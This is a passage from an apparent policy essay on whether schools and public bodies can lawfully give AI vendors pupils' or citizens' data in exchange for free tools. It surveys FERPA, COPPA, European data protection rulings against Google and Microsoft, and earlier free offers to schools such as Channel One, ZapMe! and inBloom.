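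The data looks more valuable when compared with the price of expert work. Suppose a teacher has five conversations a week for 36 weeks, or 180 a year. If only 3% contain useful feedback, as in the selection from WildChat, the vendor gets about five useful conversations. Each would have to be worth about $18, or 13 minutes of an expert's time, which could be a reasonable price for a good correction by an experienced teacher.

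But the vendor would not need a correction from every teacher. A free product used by 300,000 educators would cost the vendor $28.8 million a year and bring in about 1.6 million useful conversations. That is more than 100 times as many as Kleine Buening and colleagues used. For the same money, the vendor could buy about 339,000 hours of expert work at Mercor's average rate, not counting Mercor's fee. That is over three times the length of Polygence's tutoring records, and the vendor could choose the subjects, ages and languages missing from its data. It would still have to find real pupils for the experts to teach, and Google's experience suggests that this is the hard part.

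These figures depend on the cost of serving each user. If a teacher used the assistant lightly and cost the vendor $1 a month, her data would have to be worth only $12 a year to cover that cost. This is still 13 times Reddit's rate, but less than the cost of nine minutes of expert work. Acquiring data is therefore a more plausible reason to give away a lightly used product that is cheap to run than to give away one that runs long jobs every afternoon.

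All of this assumes that the vendor may train on the content. Under the teacher contracts, the vendor gets mainly labels, telemetry and ratings, which are worth much less. A company could instead learn which tasks teachers want help with by paying 3,000 of them $20 each to answer a survey. That would cost $60,000, or 20 cents for each of the 300,000 educators.

Data that links use of the tools to results may be an exception. Serving the 7,700 Estonian pupils who had activated accounts by March 2026 would cost about $740,000 a year, at $96 each. An AI company might well pay that much for a trial that followed thousands of pupils and tested what they had learned. It could not easily run such a trial without a school system's help. Mass access for teachers or civil servants is much harder to justify as a way to get data, because most of the additional data would repeat what the company already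 has.

### How France collects this data and keeps it public

The French government has shown that a public body can collect data for AI training without leaving one company in control of it. Its compar:IA website opened to the public in October 2024. Visitors type a question, get answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better answer. The site then names the models and estimates how much energy they used.

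Termignon and colleagues report that by February 2026 people had submitted more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, about 89% of them in French. Users don't need an account, but they must first tick a box agreeing that others may reuse the data. The government publishes the data under an open licence, so a small French company can use it on the same terms as Google.

Users of compar:IA also exchange data for free AI, but the site tells them so and the public keeps the data. Google, Microsoft and other companies supplied computing credits at first. The project now pays for its own model use.

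A government pays for this collection, which suggests that it considers French-language data worth having. The evidence of demand from AI developers is weaker. By February, 778 people had asked for access on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Of the 25 who answered a survey, eight said they mostly used the data to train models and five said they represented private companies. Large developers may have used the data without telling anyone, since a second government site offers it without requiring a request.

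The licence lets developers train on the prompts and votes, but they may use the answers from proprietary models, and from some open ones, only for analysis and evaluation. A French company therefore can't train its model on ChatGPT's answers from the collection, but it could give the prompts to its own model and use the votes to learn what French speakers prefer.

Schools already use compar:IA widely, and the team expected more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026 through Pix, a national platform for digital skills. This makes privacy a serious concern. Before publication, the team uses a model to check each conversation for personal data and excludes those where it finds any, about 5% of the total. The filter could still miss an essay that identifies a pupil only through a combination of details, and the government cannot recall every copy of a public file once others have downloaded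 it.

The open site is therefore better for general questions than for pupils' records or case files. For professional work, Termignon and colleagues suggest separate sites with selected participants, explicit consent and stricter access rules. A ministry could use one to collect teachers' corrections of AI comments on invented essays, then license the results to any company that accepted the ministry's conditions.

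## Who has the right to give the data away

Visitors to compar:IA tick a box before they submit their questions. When a teacher pastes a pupil's essay into an AI assistant, the pupil makes no such choice and may never hear about it. If the school gives the vendor rights over the essay in return for free software, it is trading away something that partly belongs to the pupil.

### Why a school's agreement is not the pupil's consent

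A person consents to a use of her data only if she knows about the use and can refuse without a penalty. But children have to attend school, the school chooses the software, and a pupil who won't use it can't do the assignment. Benefit claimants are in a similar position, because they can't take their claim to a different agency. Critics conclude that an institution's agreement with a vendor can't count as consent from the people whose data the institution holds.

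Schools do many things without consent because the law gives them duties and the authority to carry them out. They set exams, keep attendance registers and give bus companies pupils' addresses. Defenders of data sharing say the same authority covers software. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Who Exactly IS a "School Official" Anyway?* compares a school's vendor to the company that runs a bank's website, which in practice acts as the "banker" when a customer checks her balance. On this view, the vendor is the school's agent and needs no separate permission from the pupil.

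This reply justifies only what the agent does for the school. A bus company needs addresses to collect the children, but it has no right to use them to sell holidays to parents, and the school can't grant that right in exchange for a cheaper bus. Similarly, an AI company is working for the school when it comments on a student's essay, but training its general model on that essay mostly benefits the company.

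Maths tutoring software that has learned from last year's mistakes may help this year's pupils, so others argue that helping a vendor improve its product is part of a school's job. By the same argument, a school could hand over records to any supplier whose product improves with data. A legislature could weigh the benefits against the risks and decide to allow this, but a school district is badly placed to do so because it saves the money while its pupils bear the risk.

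### FERPA and the "school official"

FERPA, the federal law on education records, generally requires schools to get a parent's written consent before disclosing identifiable information from a student's record. Students give their own consent once they turn 18 or enter college. The law has many exceptions, and AI vendors usually rely on the one for school officials, which also covers teachers and other staff.

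An outside company can count as a school official if it meets four conditions, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Who is a “school official” under FERPA?*:

1. It performs a service for which the school would otherwise use employees.
2. The school directly controls how it uses and maintains the records.
3. It uses identifiable information only for the purpose for which the school disclosed it, and obeys FERPA's limits on passing it on.
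4. It meets the criteria for a school official with a legitimate educational interest, which the school sets out in its annual notice of FERPA rights.

None of this requires parental consent, so the school's direct control of the records has to provide much of the protection that consent otherwise would.

To have direct control, a district must be able to decide what happens to its records on OpenAI's computers, but it doesn't have to run those computers. It usually gets that power from a contract. AACRAO, an association of college registrars and admissions officers, warns in *Ask the FERPA Professors* that accepting a vendor's standard online terms instead creates significant compliance risks. Anthropic can change its K-12 terms by itself, which is hard to reconcile with direct control. OpenAI's student privacy agreement meets the requirement more easily because neither side can amend it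 alone.

The third condition should prevent a vendor from training a general model on identifiable essays, because the school disclosed them to get comments on the writing. But FERPA's regulations also let a school, or a company holding its records, release de-identified records without consent, which Clarke (2026) criticises as a loophole. FERPA's test for de-identification takes account of other available information, as the definition in OpenAI's privacy agreement does, but again the company may be the one applying it. Clarke dates the last significant changes to the regulations to 2011, which was long before language models could match anonymous writing to its authors.

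FERPA is also hard for families to enforce. The Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that students can't sue under it. The Department of Education can withhold a school's federal funding, or bar a company that misused records from receiving more for at least five years.

### A teacher with a free Claude account

Anthropic promised student data protections aligned with FERPA when it launched Claude for Teachers. In August 2026, it clarified that teachers who upload student work without their district's approval might still break the law, Sparks reports. Anthropic leaves the decision to authorise uploads to the school or district, so teachers without authorisation must keep identifiable student information out of the tool.

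Suppose a teacher with an individual account wants to adapt a lesson for a pupil with dyslexia and uploads the pupil's support plan. The table applies FERPA's four conditions to her account and to one that her district manages.

| Condition | Individual teacher account | District account |
|---|---|---|
| A service that employees would otherwise perform | Probably met, since she would otherwise adapt the lesson herself | Probably met |
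| The school's direct control of the records | Not met, since she accepted the terms and controls the account | Met if the contract and settings give the district real control |
| Use only for the purpose of the disclosure | Anthropic promises this | Anthropic promises this |
| The school's published criteria | Doubtful, since the school may not know about the account | The district can make sure its criteria cover the vendor |

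The teacher may read the plan because she is a school official, but she can't make a company a school official. Uploading the plan could break the law even if Anthropic never trained on it and deleted it a minute later, so a promise not to train can't replace the school's authority.

Authorisation from the district may not be enough either. It would satisfy Anthropic's instructions, but the district still couldn't read or delete the teacher's chats as it could in its own Claude organisation. Anthropic's addendum for public schools, which puts the contract under state law, doesn't apply to individual accounts. A careful district would set up its own organisation before it let teachers enter support plans into Claude. Until then, the teacher could ask for a lesson suited to a 12-year-old who reads slowly and leave out anything that could identify the child.

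Anthropic's clarification is a sensible reading of FERPA, but it works only if teachers know the rule and follow it. The company says the school decides, yet it offers individual accounts that a teacher can open without involving the school.

### What COPPA says about AI training

Children under 13 have further protection under COPPA, the federal law on children's online privacy. It applies to services directed to children and to services whose operators know they are collecting personal information from a child. Operators must notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting it. The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) amended the detailed requirements and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

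Under the amended COPPA rule, a company needs separate parental consent to disclose a child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is "integral" to the service, as the law firm Venable explains in *FTC Finalizes COPPA Rule Changes* (2025). The Commission said in its commentary that disclosures to train or develop AI are not integral, according to Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025). A parent can therefore let a child use a reading app but refuse to let its maker send recordings of the child to an AI company for training.

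The commentary does not cover a company that trains its own model on what children type into its own service, because the company is not disclosing the data to a third party. Such a company still needs the ordinary parental consent, and its notice must explain how it will use the information.

COPPA also does little about essays that teachers upload, because it covers information collected online from children. ChatGPT for Teachers and Claude for Teachers have no pupil accounts, so the company gets a pupil's essay from an adult. The law is more relevant when a primary school gives its pupils Gemini accounts, because Google then collects information directly from children.

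The Commission had also proposed a formal exception that would have let schools authorise data collection for educational purposes in place of parents. It shelved the idea because the Department of Education was planning its own changes to FERPA, and the two sets of rules might have conflicted.

The Federal Trade Commission still relies on its existing guidance, which it applied in its case against the classroom platform Edmodo. Under that guidance, a school can consent on parents' behalf only if the company uses the information for the school's benefit and for no other commercial purpose. Using the data to train a general chatbot that the company sells to everyone would almost certainly fail that test. It is less clear whether the company could use the data to improve the classroom product that collected it.

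### What a strong state law adds

Illinois goes further than FERPA on who may make the agreement. Its Student Online Personal Protection Act, a stronger version of which took effect in July 2021, requires a written agreement before a school shares pupils' information with an education technology company. Each school must adopt a policy on which employees may sign such agreements, and an agreement that violates the act is void. If a Chicago teacher without authority to sign accepts a vendor's terms and uploads a pupil's support plan, she has probably not made a valid agreement for the school.

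Schools must also tell the public which companies they have agreements with, so a parent can find out about a vendor without asking each teacher. The act bans companies from selling pupils' information, using it for targeted advertising, or building profiles of pupils for purposes unrelated to school.

The Illinois act is weaker on AI training. It lets a company use information to develop and improve its own service, and a vendor could argue that this includes training its tutoring model. A contract that forbids training would protect pupils better here. The act also covers only services designed and marketed for schools, so it probably doesn't cover an ordinary ChatGPT account, even if a teacher uses one for marking. Families depend on the state's attorney general to enforce the act.

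### Denmark's dispute over Google's own purposes

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. Consent is one possible basis, but the regulation treats consent given to public authorities as doubtful, because people often can't refuse them. Schools usually rely instead on a public-interest task that the law assigns them. The dispute in Denmark was about whether that task included helping Google improve its products.

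The Helsingør case began in 2019, when a father complained about a YouTube account created for his child at school. In July 2022 the Danish data protection authority banned the municipality from using Google's Chromebooks and Workspace for Education, as the European Data Protection Board's *The Danish DPA imposes a ban on the use of Google Workspace* (2022) describes. The authority suspended the ban in September and told Helsingør, and later 52 other municipalities, to establish exactly what Google did with pupils' data.

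Their inquiry found that Google handled the content of pupils' documents in Workspace as a processor, and promised not to use it for marketing or product improvement. But Google was the controller for technical records of how pupils used Workspace, and for all personal data in the ChromeOS operating system and the Chrome browser. The municipalities' contracts didn't cover ChromeOS or the browser, which came under Google's general terms, a contract between Google and the pupil or her parents.

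Google used the data it controlled to maintain and improve products, measure performance and develop new features. It said its engineers studied overall patterns and had no interest in what any particular user did.

Denmark's data protection authority, Datatilsynet (2024), held that school law allowed municipalities to share data with Google so that it could deliver its services, keep them secure and reliable, communicate with customers and meet legal duties. Under the ruling, municipalities could not share data for Google to improve Workspace, ChromeOS and Chrome, or to measure the performance of ChromeOS and Chrome or develop new features for them.

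KL, the association of Danish municipalities, had argued that software soon goes out of date unless its maker learns from how people use it, and that schools can't prepare pupils for the future with outdated tools. Datatilsynet agreed that schools needed up-to-date tools. But it pointed out that pupils have to use the tools their school chooses, and that Google sells the same products to other customers, so the improvements also strengthen Google's position in the market. Google combined the data into general patterns, which made its use of the data less intrusive, but the school law still didn't authorise that use.

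KL also argued that a municipality needed authority only to share data for the delivery of the service, and that Google had to justify its own later uses. Datatilsynet disagreed, because the municipalities knew about those uses when they shared the data. A school therefore can't avoid responsibility for the use of that data in product development by saying that it only wanted the service.

The authority offered three ways to comply: the municipalities could stop sending Google the data, Google could stop using it for the disputed purposes, or parliament could pass a sufficiently clear law. It also urged legislators to decide how far the social contract allows public bodies to share citizens' data in such arrangements.

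KL asked the government for a legal basis, but Google agreed to stop using the data for those purposes before parliament acted, according to DK Nyt's *KL*. Later in 2024 the authority accepted that the municipalities had complied with the order (DK Nyt, *Datatilsynet godkender Chromebook-løsning*, 2024). Schools kept their Chromebooks, but Google could no longer use pupils' data for general product development.

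Goldschmieding (2026) reports in *Nyt om persondataret i Danmark* that on 29 January 2026 the authority seriously criticised 51 municipalities over their use of Google's products. This time it had looked closely at the subcontractors that handled data for Google outside the EU. It also warned municipalities that they would probably break the law if they did not apply the settings KL had specified to block unauthorised uses. According to Goldschmieding, the authority said the whole affair could have been avoided if the municipalities had made the usual checks before acquiring the product.

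The Danish decisions concerned Google's older school products and did not cover AI training. But if school law doesn't let a company use aggregated technical records to improve a browser, it probably doesn't let one train a general model on pupils' essays either. The same reasoning could also affect AI companies that promise not to train on conversations but still classify them to learn how people use their products. A Danish school would need to know whether the vendor does this only to deliver the service or also to develop products for its other customers.

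### How Dutch schools changed Google's terms

Dutch schools and universities had won a similar concession from Google in 2021, which they negotiated jointly through two education cooperatives, SURF and SIVON. Privacy Company, a consultancy, had carried out a data protection impact assessment of Workspace for Education for two universities. Such an assessment is a systematic study of how a service handles personal data and what could go wrong. This one identified eight high risks, according to the consultancy's *Google mitigates 8 high privacy risks for Workspace for Education* (2021).

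One of the main problems was diagnostic data, Google's records of how individuals used the service. Google decided for itself how to use these records, described its purposes vaguely and could change them at any time. Schools could not limit Google to purposes they had approved.

Under the new agreement, Google became a processor for diagnostic data and could use it only to deliver, secure and update the service. The Dutch technology magazine Computable reports that Google could not use pupils' data for advertising, marketing, profiling or big-data analysis. Google also agreed to develop a version of Chromebooks and the Chrome browser for which it would act as a processor. The agreement averted possible action by the Dutch data protection authority.

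The agreement still allowed some product development, because keeping the service up to date included adding new functions to services the school already used. But Google had to do this as the school's processor and could no longer choose new purposes for the data on its own.

Privacy Company's later *Verification research Google Workspace for Education* reported that Google had taken the agreed measures and that no known high risks remained, provided that institutions followed the firm's advice. The exception was video calls about sensitive matters such as illness or faith, because of transfers outside the EU. This check is better evidence than a revised contract alone, although the firm was checking the results of a process it had helped to start.

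Google Cloud later announced plans to offer similar commitments more widely and, with limited exceptions, to act as a processor for service data, its term for these technical records. But in June 2023 Danish municipalities still described Google as the controller for Workspace service data, so the earlier concession to another country's schools had not automatically protected Danish pupils.

The Dutch approach was quicker than Denmark's and did not put schools through a ban first. But it required expert negotiators, money for a technical assessment, and enough customers for Google to care about losing them. A single school has none of these, which is one reason the American Federation of Teachers is negotiating with AI companies on behalf of many schools.

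### Austria's decisions on Microsoft 365 Education

Schools that change suppliers still face the question of whether they have the right to give the data away. In February 2024 the Danish regulator warned schools that moving to Microsoft 365 would raise a "corresponding issue", according to IAPP's *Denmark's DPA explains system migration concerns following Chromebook case* (2024). An Austrian case soon showed that a school may know little about what Microsoft does.

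A pupil's father, working with the privacy group noyb, asked what data Microsoft 365 Education held about his child. According to CyberInsider, the school, the education ministry and Microsoft referred him to one another, and none could explain what data had been collected. In June 2024 noyb filed two complaints with Austria's data protection authority.

The authority decided the first case in October 2025. It found that Microsoft had unlawfully tracked the pupil and that the responses to the request for data were incomplete. Tar (2025) reports in *Microsoft's education software broke EU privacy rules, Austrian regulator finds* that the authority ordered the school and ministry to disclose more and required Microsoft to explain how it used data for its own business purposes. Those purposes included "business modeling", a term that would explain almost nothing to a parent.

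The authority also found that Microsoft had not fully informed the ministry about its use of data. According to noyb, this made it practically impossible for local schools to give families the information the GDPR requires. This lack of information also undermines the idea that the vendor acts as the school's agent, because a school can't authorise or control a use it doesn't know about.

The second decision, on 21 January 2026, concerned cookies, small files that a website stores on a user's device. According to noyb (2026), Microsoft stated in its documentation that these cookies analysed users' behaviour, collected browser data and were used for advertising. The school and the ministry said they had not known about the cookies before the complaints. The authority found that Microsoft had no legal basis for this tracking and gave it four weeks to stop using cookies that were not technically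 necessary, AFP reports. Microsoft said it was reviewing the decision and defended the product's compliance.

The practical effect so far is narrower than the finding. noyb, the group that brought the case, says the order requires Microsoft to stop tracking the pupil who complained, and predicts wider consequences for Microsoft 365. Other schools will need to check whether Microsoft has removed the cookies for their pupils too.

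### The training rule for US federal agencies

Federal agencies have a more direct rule on AI training. The White House Office of Management and Budget's 2025 memorandum *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) requires contracts to "permanently prohibit" vendors from using non-public agency inputs, and the resulting outputs, to further train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent.

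"Permanently" means that the ban should outlast the contract. If an agency stops using ChatGPT, its old memoranda shouldn't become training data the following year. The rule also covers outputs, so a vendor couldn't train on the assistant's summaries of those memoranda instead. The vendor could still train a private model for the agency's own use, since the public couldn't buy or use that model.

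The requirement of agency consent should also prevent a vendor from treating one employee's click as permission for the whole agency. The memorandum doesn't name the official who may consent, so the contract should. The training ban doesn't clearly cover other uses, such as classifying prompts to see which tasks are popular. Another provision helps limit those uses by requiring agencies to make clear that a vendor may collect and keep their information only when reasonably necessary for the contract's intended purposes.

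The memorandum instructs agencies, so it binds a vendor only if the agency or GSA puts the training ban in a contract. It applies to contracts based on solicitations issued from 30 September 2025, and to options exercised after that date to renew or extend older contracts. GSA announced the first ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini deals in August 2025, so the memorandum did not formally require a training ban in them at the start, although OpenAI had promised federal agencies one.

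The Office of Management and Budget also exempted national security systems, the intelligence agencies and common commercial products with some AI built in. A word processor that uses AI to correct spelling would probably be exempt, unless the agency used it mainly for its AI functions. When a vendor adds an AI assistant to software that an agency already has, officials may not notice that the rule now covers the product.

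The agency can waive the training ban, but the people described in its files have no say under the memorandum. The Privacy Act of 1974 gives them some protection. It generally stops an agency from disclosing a person's record without that person's written consent, though it has a dozen or so exceptions, including one for a "routine use" compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. It would be hard to argue that training a commercial chatbot is compatible with deciding someone's benefit claim. An agency has a much stronger right to share a draft procurement guide that contains nothing about any individual, because the guide is the government's own work.

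## What became of earlier free offers to schools

Decades before AI assistants existed, American schools accepted free technology from companies and argued about what the companies got in return. In several cases, the companies wanted an audience or data for advertising. Other offers came from a company settling lawsuits and from foundations that hoped to improve teaching.

### Channel One's televisions

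In 1989 two advertising executives from Tennessee, Chris Whittle and Ed Winter, founded Channel One and offered secondary schools free televisions and satellite dishes. In return, schools had to show pupils a daily 12-minute news programme that included two minutes of commercials for products such as Snickers and Clearasil. They had to show it on at least 180 days a year, according to Cuban in *Whatever Happened to Channel One?*, or on at least 90% of school days, according to the campaign group Obligation, Inc. On Cuban's figure, a pupil watched 36 hours of Channel One a year, including six hours of advertising.

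Channel One could not collect information about individual pupils through its television broadcast, which only transmitted one way. The company sold advertisers the pupils' attention instead. Joel Babbit, a former president of the company, boasted that advertisers got "kids who cannot go to the bathroom, cannot change the station".

The offer was popular with schools. By 2000, 8 million children in 12,000 schools were watching Channel One every school day, according to Eagle Forum (2000), a conservative group that opposed the programme. Critics on the left, such as Ralph Nader, opposed it too, but it stayed on the air until May 2018 (Next TV, *Channel One Going Dark*).

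The market probably did more than the critics to end it. By 2005 much of the free equipment was old, and some schools were buying new sets anyway. "We don't need the free televisions," a spokesman for one large district told Education Week (2005). Schools that could easily afford a television had less reason to give up 36 hours of class time a year for a free one.

### ZapMe!'s computer labs

ZapMe!, a company in San Ramon, California, made schools a similar offer with computers in the late 1990s. It lent a school 15 machines and software that gave access to as many as 10,000 approved websites, with an advertisement always visible in the lower left corner of the screen. According to the campaigners' newsletter *Victory! ZapMe Zapped*, schools had to agree that students would use the computers for at least four hours a day. Over a 180-day school year, that comes to 10,800 hours of use across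 the 15 computers.

Unlike a television, a networked computer can collect data about its user. ZapMe! knew pupils' age and sex and the zip code of their school. It shared this information, in combined form, with advertisers such as Kodak and the tutoring company Sylvan Learning Centers, according to BusinessWeek extracts in a debate handbook from the University of Vermont. ZapMe! said the tracking was anonymous, but it still acquired data about pupils for its own purposes. The 1999 case study *Integrating the Schoolhouse and the Marketplace* observed that schools very often had to provide access to students and to information about their families in exchange for a computer lab.

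Schools may not have understood the data collection that came with these offers. Jeff Chester of the Center for Media Education told Education Week (2000) that schools deserved "an F when it comes to knowledge of data collection".

In January 2000 a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to every state governor, accusing ZapMe! of invading students' privacy without their parents' permission. It also urged partners such as Dell and Microsoft to break with the company, as Education Week's *Technology Update* (2000) reported. ZapMe!'s shares fell 11% in two days, according to InternetNews' *Will ZapME! Get Whittled Down To Size?*

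That November, ZapMe! told 2,300 schools to return the computers or start paying for them. It would no longer use advertising revenue to subsidise the labs, and had turned to selling fast internet connections to businesses, according to the Associated Press' *Co cancels free computers program* (2000). Campaigners claimed victory. They may well have frightened off some sponsors, but the dot-com crash was also under way, and a company that depended on internet advertising would have struggled even without the campaign.

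### Google's scanning of student email

Google Apps for Education, the forerunner of Workspace for Education, gave schools free email and document software. Google turned advertisements off by default in these accounts, but a school's administrator could turn them on. A court filing in early 2014 revealed that Google was scanning students' email. Price (2014) explains in *Privacy* that Google showed no advertisements in the education version of Gmail but still scanned messages for "advertising purposes".

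On 30 April 2014 Google announced that it had permanently stopped this scanning. In *Protecting students with Google Apps* (Bout, 2014), the director of Google for Education said the company could no longer collect or use student data from these services for advertising. Google also removed the switch that let administrators turn advertisements on. More than 30 million students, teachers and administrators were using the product by then.

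The announcement followed "months of silence on the issue", according to Campus Technology's *Google Turns Off Ad Scanning in Apps for Education Permanently* (2014). TechCentral.ie's *Google stops scanning Gmail messages for ads in Apps for Education* (2014) reports that Google was facing at least one lawsuit over email scanning, and that competitors such as Microsoft had long criticised the practice. The lawsuit probably mattered most, because a school that saw no advertisements had little reason to suspect Google was scanning its email for advertising.

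In February 2021 Google announced that it would end unlimited free storage for education customers. From July 2022, the users at each existing institution would share 100 terabytes. That allows 100 gigabytes each in a school with 1,000 users, but 2 gigabytes each in a university with 50,000, which is less than the 15 gigabytes in a free consumer account. A university with years of research files in Google's system had to delete or move some of them, or pay for more space.

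Email and documents stayed free, and most schools probably never came near the storage limit. The institutions that had relied most on the promise of unlimited storage had the most data to move.

### Edmodo's use of children's data

Edmodo ran a free online platform where teachers could set up virtual classrooms and share materials. It collected pupils' names, email addresses, dates of birth and phone numbers, partly to provide advertising, according to Hunton's *FTC Publishes Proposed Order Against Ed Tech Provider Edmodo*. In May 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced an order against the company for using children's data for advertising without parental consent.

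The FTC also alleged that Edmodo had left schools and teachers to get parents' consent while giving them confusing and inaccurate information about how to do it. Teachers who signed up for the free classroom website had unknowingly taken on part of the company's legal work. The case was the first in which the agency alleged an unfair practice in a company's dealings with schools, according to Mondaq's *The Warnings Were Real*.

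Under the order, Edmodo may not make a child provide more information than an activity reasonably requires. If it relies on a school's authorisation, it may not use the data for advertising or user profiles, according to the FTC's guidance. The order also requires Edmodo to delete any models or algorithms it built with children's data collected without proper consent.

The order came too late to help the pupils. According to the law firm Willkie, Edmodo had already suspended its American operations in 2022, during the investigation, and the order suspended the $6 million penalty because the company could not pay it. The case now matters mainly as a warning to other companies. In THE Journal's *FTC Suit Against Edmodo is a Warning Shot for Ed Tech* (2023), a lawyer also advises schools to find out how a provider makes its money before they sign up.

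### Microsoft's offer to poor schools

Free technology can also raise problems unrelated to data. In November 2001 Microsoft proposed to settle more than 100 lawsuits over the price of its software by supplying technology to schools. The plan would have helped schools serving nearly 7 million of America's poorest children (Microsoft, 2001). In exchange, Microsoft would have escaped the claims of millions of customers who said it had overcharged them.

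The parties' *Settlement Agreement* (2001), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, covered public schools where at least 70% of pupils qualified for free or cheaper meals. Over five years, Microsoft would have provided:

- $310 million for a new foundation, and up to $100 million more to match other donors' gifts at $1 for every $2
- $90 million for teacher training
- a guarantee that at least 200,000 refurbished computers a year would be available for schools to buy
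- free copies of Windows, Office and other Microsoft programs.

*Microsoft's Technology-Giveaway Plan Rejected* (Trotter, 2002) reports that the software in the plan was worth as much as $1 billion at Microsoft's discounted school prices. It made up well over half the plan's advertised value but would have cost Microsoft very little to supply.

The agreement let schools choose other companies' products, but its grants made some choices much cheaper than others. The foundation could pay only a third of the cost of a new computer. For a refurbished one, it could pay all but $50 of the price, or half if the machine cost less than $100. A school would have paid $600 towards a new $900 Macintosh and $50 towards a refurbished $150 PC that came with Windows. The programme included refurbished Macintoshes, but Apple expected most of the machines to be PCs.

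Smaller software companies said that free Microsoft products would cost them sales. Fifty-six education technology specialists signed a letter of objection, and many educators rejected Microsoft's claim that the plan would not favour particular brands. Microsoft replied that it had changed the agreement so that schools could choose their own software and platform (Microsoft, 2002).

Judge J. Frederick Motz refused to preliminarily approve the settlement in *In re Microsoft Corp. Antitrust Litigation* (Motz, 2002). The opening of his opinion, reproduced in Openlaw's *The Microsoft Case*, gives two reasons. He couldn't judge whether the settlement was adequate because nobody had shown how much the customers' claims were worth. He also found that the foundation had too little money to achieve its charitable purpose and to ensure that the plan would not harm competition.

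CRN's *Judge Scuttles Microsoft Private Suit Settlement* reports that Motz worried about "flooding" part of the school market with Microsoft products, since Apple had traditionally been stronger there. He agreed with critics that the free software could look like "court-approved predatory pricing". He suggested that Microsoft give more money for new computers or other companies' software, according to Pinsent Masons' *Microsoft schools settlement rejected*. With cash, schools could have chosen whether to buy Microsoft's products.

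A judge reviewed the plan only because Microsoft needed court approval to end the lawsuits. A company that gives schools its software outside a legal settlement, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, doesn't need that approval.

### inBloom's shared database

inBloom was a non-profit with $100 million from the Gates Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation, and it closed 14 months after its launch in February 2013. It offered to bring together pupil records that schools kept in many separate systems, so that teachers could see them in one place and learning apps could use them. Nine states with more than 11 million students (inBloom) took part at first.

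Education Week (2014) reported that the service was free to its first clients but would charge $2 to $5 per student by 2015. At those rates, New York State, with 2.7 million pupils, would have owed between $5.4 million and $13.5 million. Schools knew the likely price in advance, whereas teachers do not know what ChatGPT or Claude will cost them after 2028.

Parents objected to the data inBloom would store rather than to its fee. The database could hold children's names, test scores, health details and disciplinary records. Leonie Haimson, who led the opposition in New York, warned that companies would use this information to develop and market products. *The Legacy of inBloom* (Bulger, McCormick and Pitcan, 2017) recounts that inBloom replied that no third party could see the data without permission from a district or state. Officials often answered worried parents with brief legal assurances,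 which made them more suspicious. Their distrust also grew because News Corp, then caught up in a phone-hacking scandal, owned most of the company that had developed the original design.

The first state withdrew in April 2013, and within seven months only three of the nine remained. New York was the most committed of them. A court there dismissed a lawsuit by parents in February 2014, but the next month the state legislature banned the state from sharing identifiable student data with a service of this kind. inBloom announced its closure in April. The new law is a better explanation for the project's collapse in New York than the lawsuit, because the parents had lost in court, though Campus Technology's *Autopsy for the Failure That Was inBloom* (2017) attributes the collapse to the lawsuit.

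inBloom's opponents objected mostly to what might happen. A Microsoft executive whom Bulger and colleagues interviewed said that inBloom had better security than most school districts. He was hardly neutral, because Bill Gates's foundation paid for most of the project, but Bulger also said that most current education technology would fail the tests people applied to inBloom.

After parents stopped one large and unusually open project, state legislators introduced more than 400 bills on student data. Schools kept collecting the same kinds of records, but they replaced the project piece by piece with many smaller, closed commercial systems that parents knew less about.

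### Khan Academy, which stayed free

The Gates Foundation also supported Khan Academy, a non-profit that publishes free lessons and exercises online. By 2012 it had 2,700 video lessons and 3 million users a month, according to Bulger and colleagues. Its lessons are still free. Heavy use suggests that people find them helpful, but doesn't measure how much they learn.

Khan Academy had several advantages over inBloom. Children could watch its lessons without their schools handing over any records, so it didn't need state contracts or legislative approval. It could also grow gradually, and Bulger and colleagues suggest that inBloom might have done better if it had started small too.

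Donations can support free videos for a long time because serving one more viewer costs very little. But when Khan Academy introduced an AI tutor, Khanmigo, in 2023, it charged families, partly to cover computing costs.

### How often each problem occurred

The table compares the seven offers. It treats Microsoft's plan separately in one respect, since schools never received anything under it.

| Offer | What the giver received or expected | What went wrong for schools or pupils | What stopped the practice |
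|---|---|---|---|
| Channel One | Two minutes of advertising a day | Service withdrawn | Probably the market |
| ZapMe! | Advertising space and audience data | Data used for advertising; price imposed; free labs withdrawn | Campaigners and the market |
| Google Apps for Education | Users, and email scanning for advertising | Data used for advertising; storage limit imposed | A lawsuit exposed the scanning; the limit remains |
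| Edmodo | Pupils' data for advertising | Data used for advertising; service withdrawn | The company closed, then a regulator acted |
| Microsoft's settlement | An end to lawsuits, and new users | Nothing, because it never began | A judge |
| inBloom | Fees by 2015 | Service withdrawn | Parents and a state law |
| Khan Academy | Support for its charitable mission | None of these problems | Nothing to stop |

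Six of these offers reached schools. Companies used pupils' data for another purpose in three, imposed a price or limit after schools had adopted the product in two, and withdrew the free service in four. ZapMe! did all three. inBloom is not counted among the offers that imposed a price late, because it announced its fee early and closed before the 2015 deadline.

None of the six is known to have sold or exposed pupils' data as it failed, but that depends on which companies are listed. The list omits ConnectEDU, which helped students plan for college and work. When it went bankrupt in 2014, the FTC warned that selling its students' personal information could break the company's privacy promises. Including ConnectEDU would have added at least one company that sold or exposed pupils' data, or came close to doing so.

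The other counts have the same weakness. People remember ZapMe! and inBloom because they caused a public row, while a free spelling game that worked for ten years gets little attention. Suppose companies made schools 1,000 free offers and 50 went badly. If reporters covered 40 of the bad offers and 10 of the good ones, 80% of the offers they covered would be failures, although only 5% of all the offers failed.

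Schools can learn from the famous cases how a free offer goes wrong, but not how likely that is. A fair estimate would require a list of every free product that a group of districts used in, say, 2015, and a record of what had happened to each by 2025.

### What carries over to AI

Advertising is the biggest difference between these offers and the current ones. It paid for Channel One and ZapMe!, and it was the purpose of Google's scanning and of some of Edmodo's data collection. Institutional AI contracts mostly exclude it. However, OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in free ChatGPT accounts and its cheapest paid plan, but not in its business and education plans. A pupil who uses a personal account for homework may therefore see advertisements, as ZapMe!'s users did, even if her teacher's school account has none.

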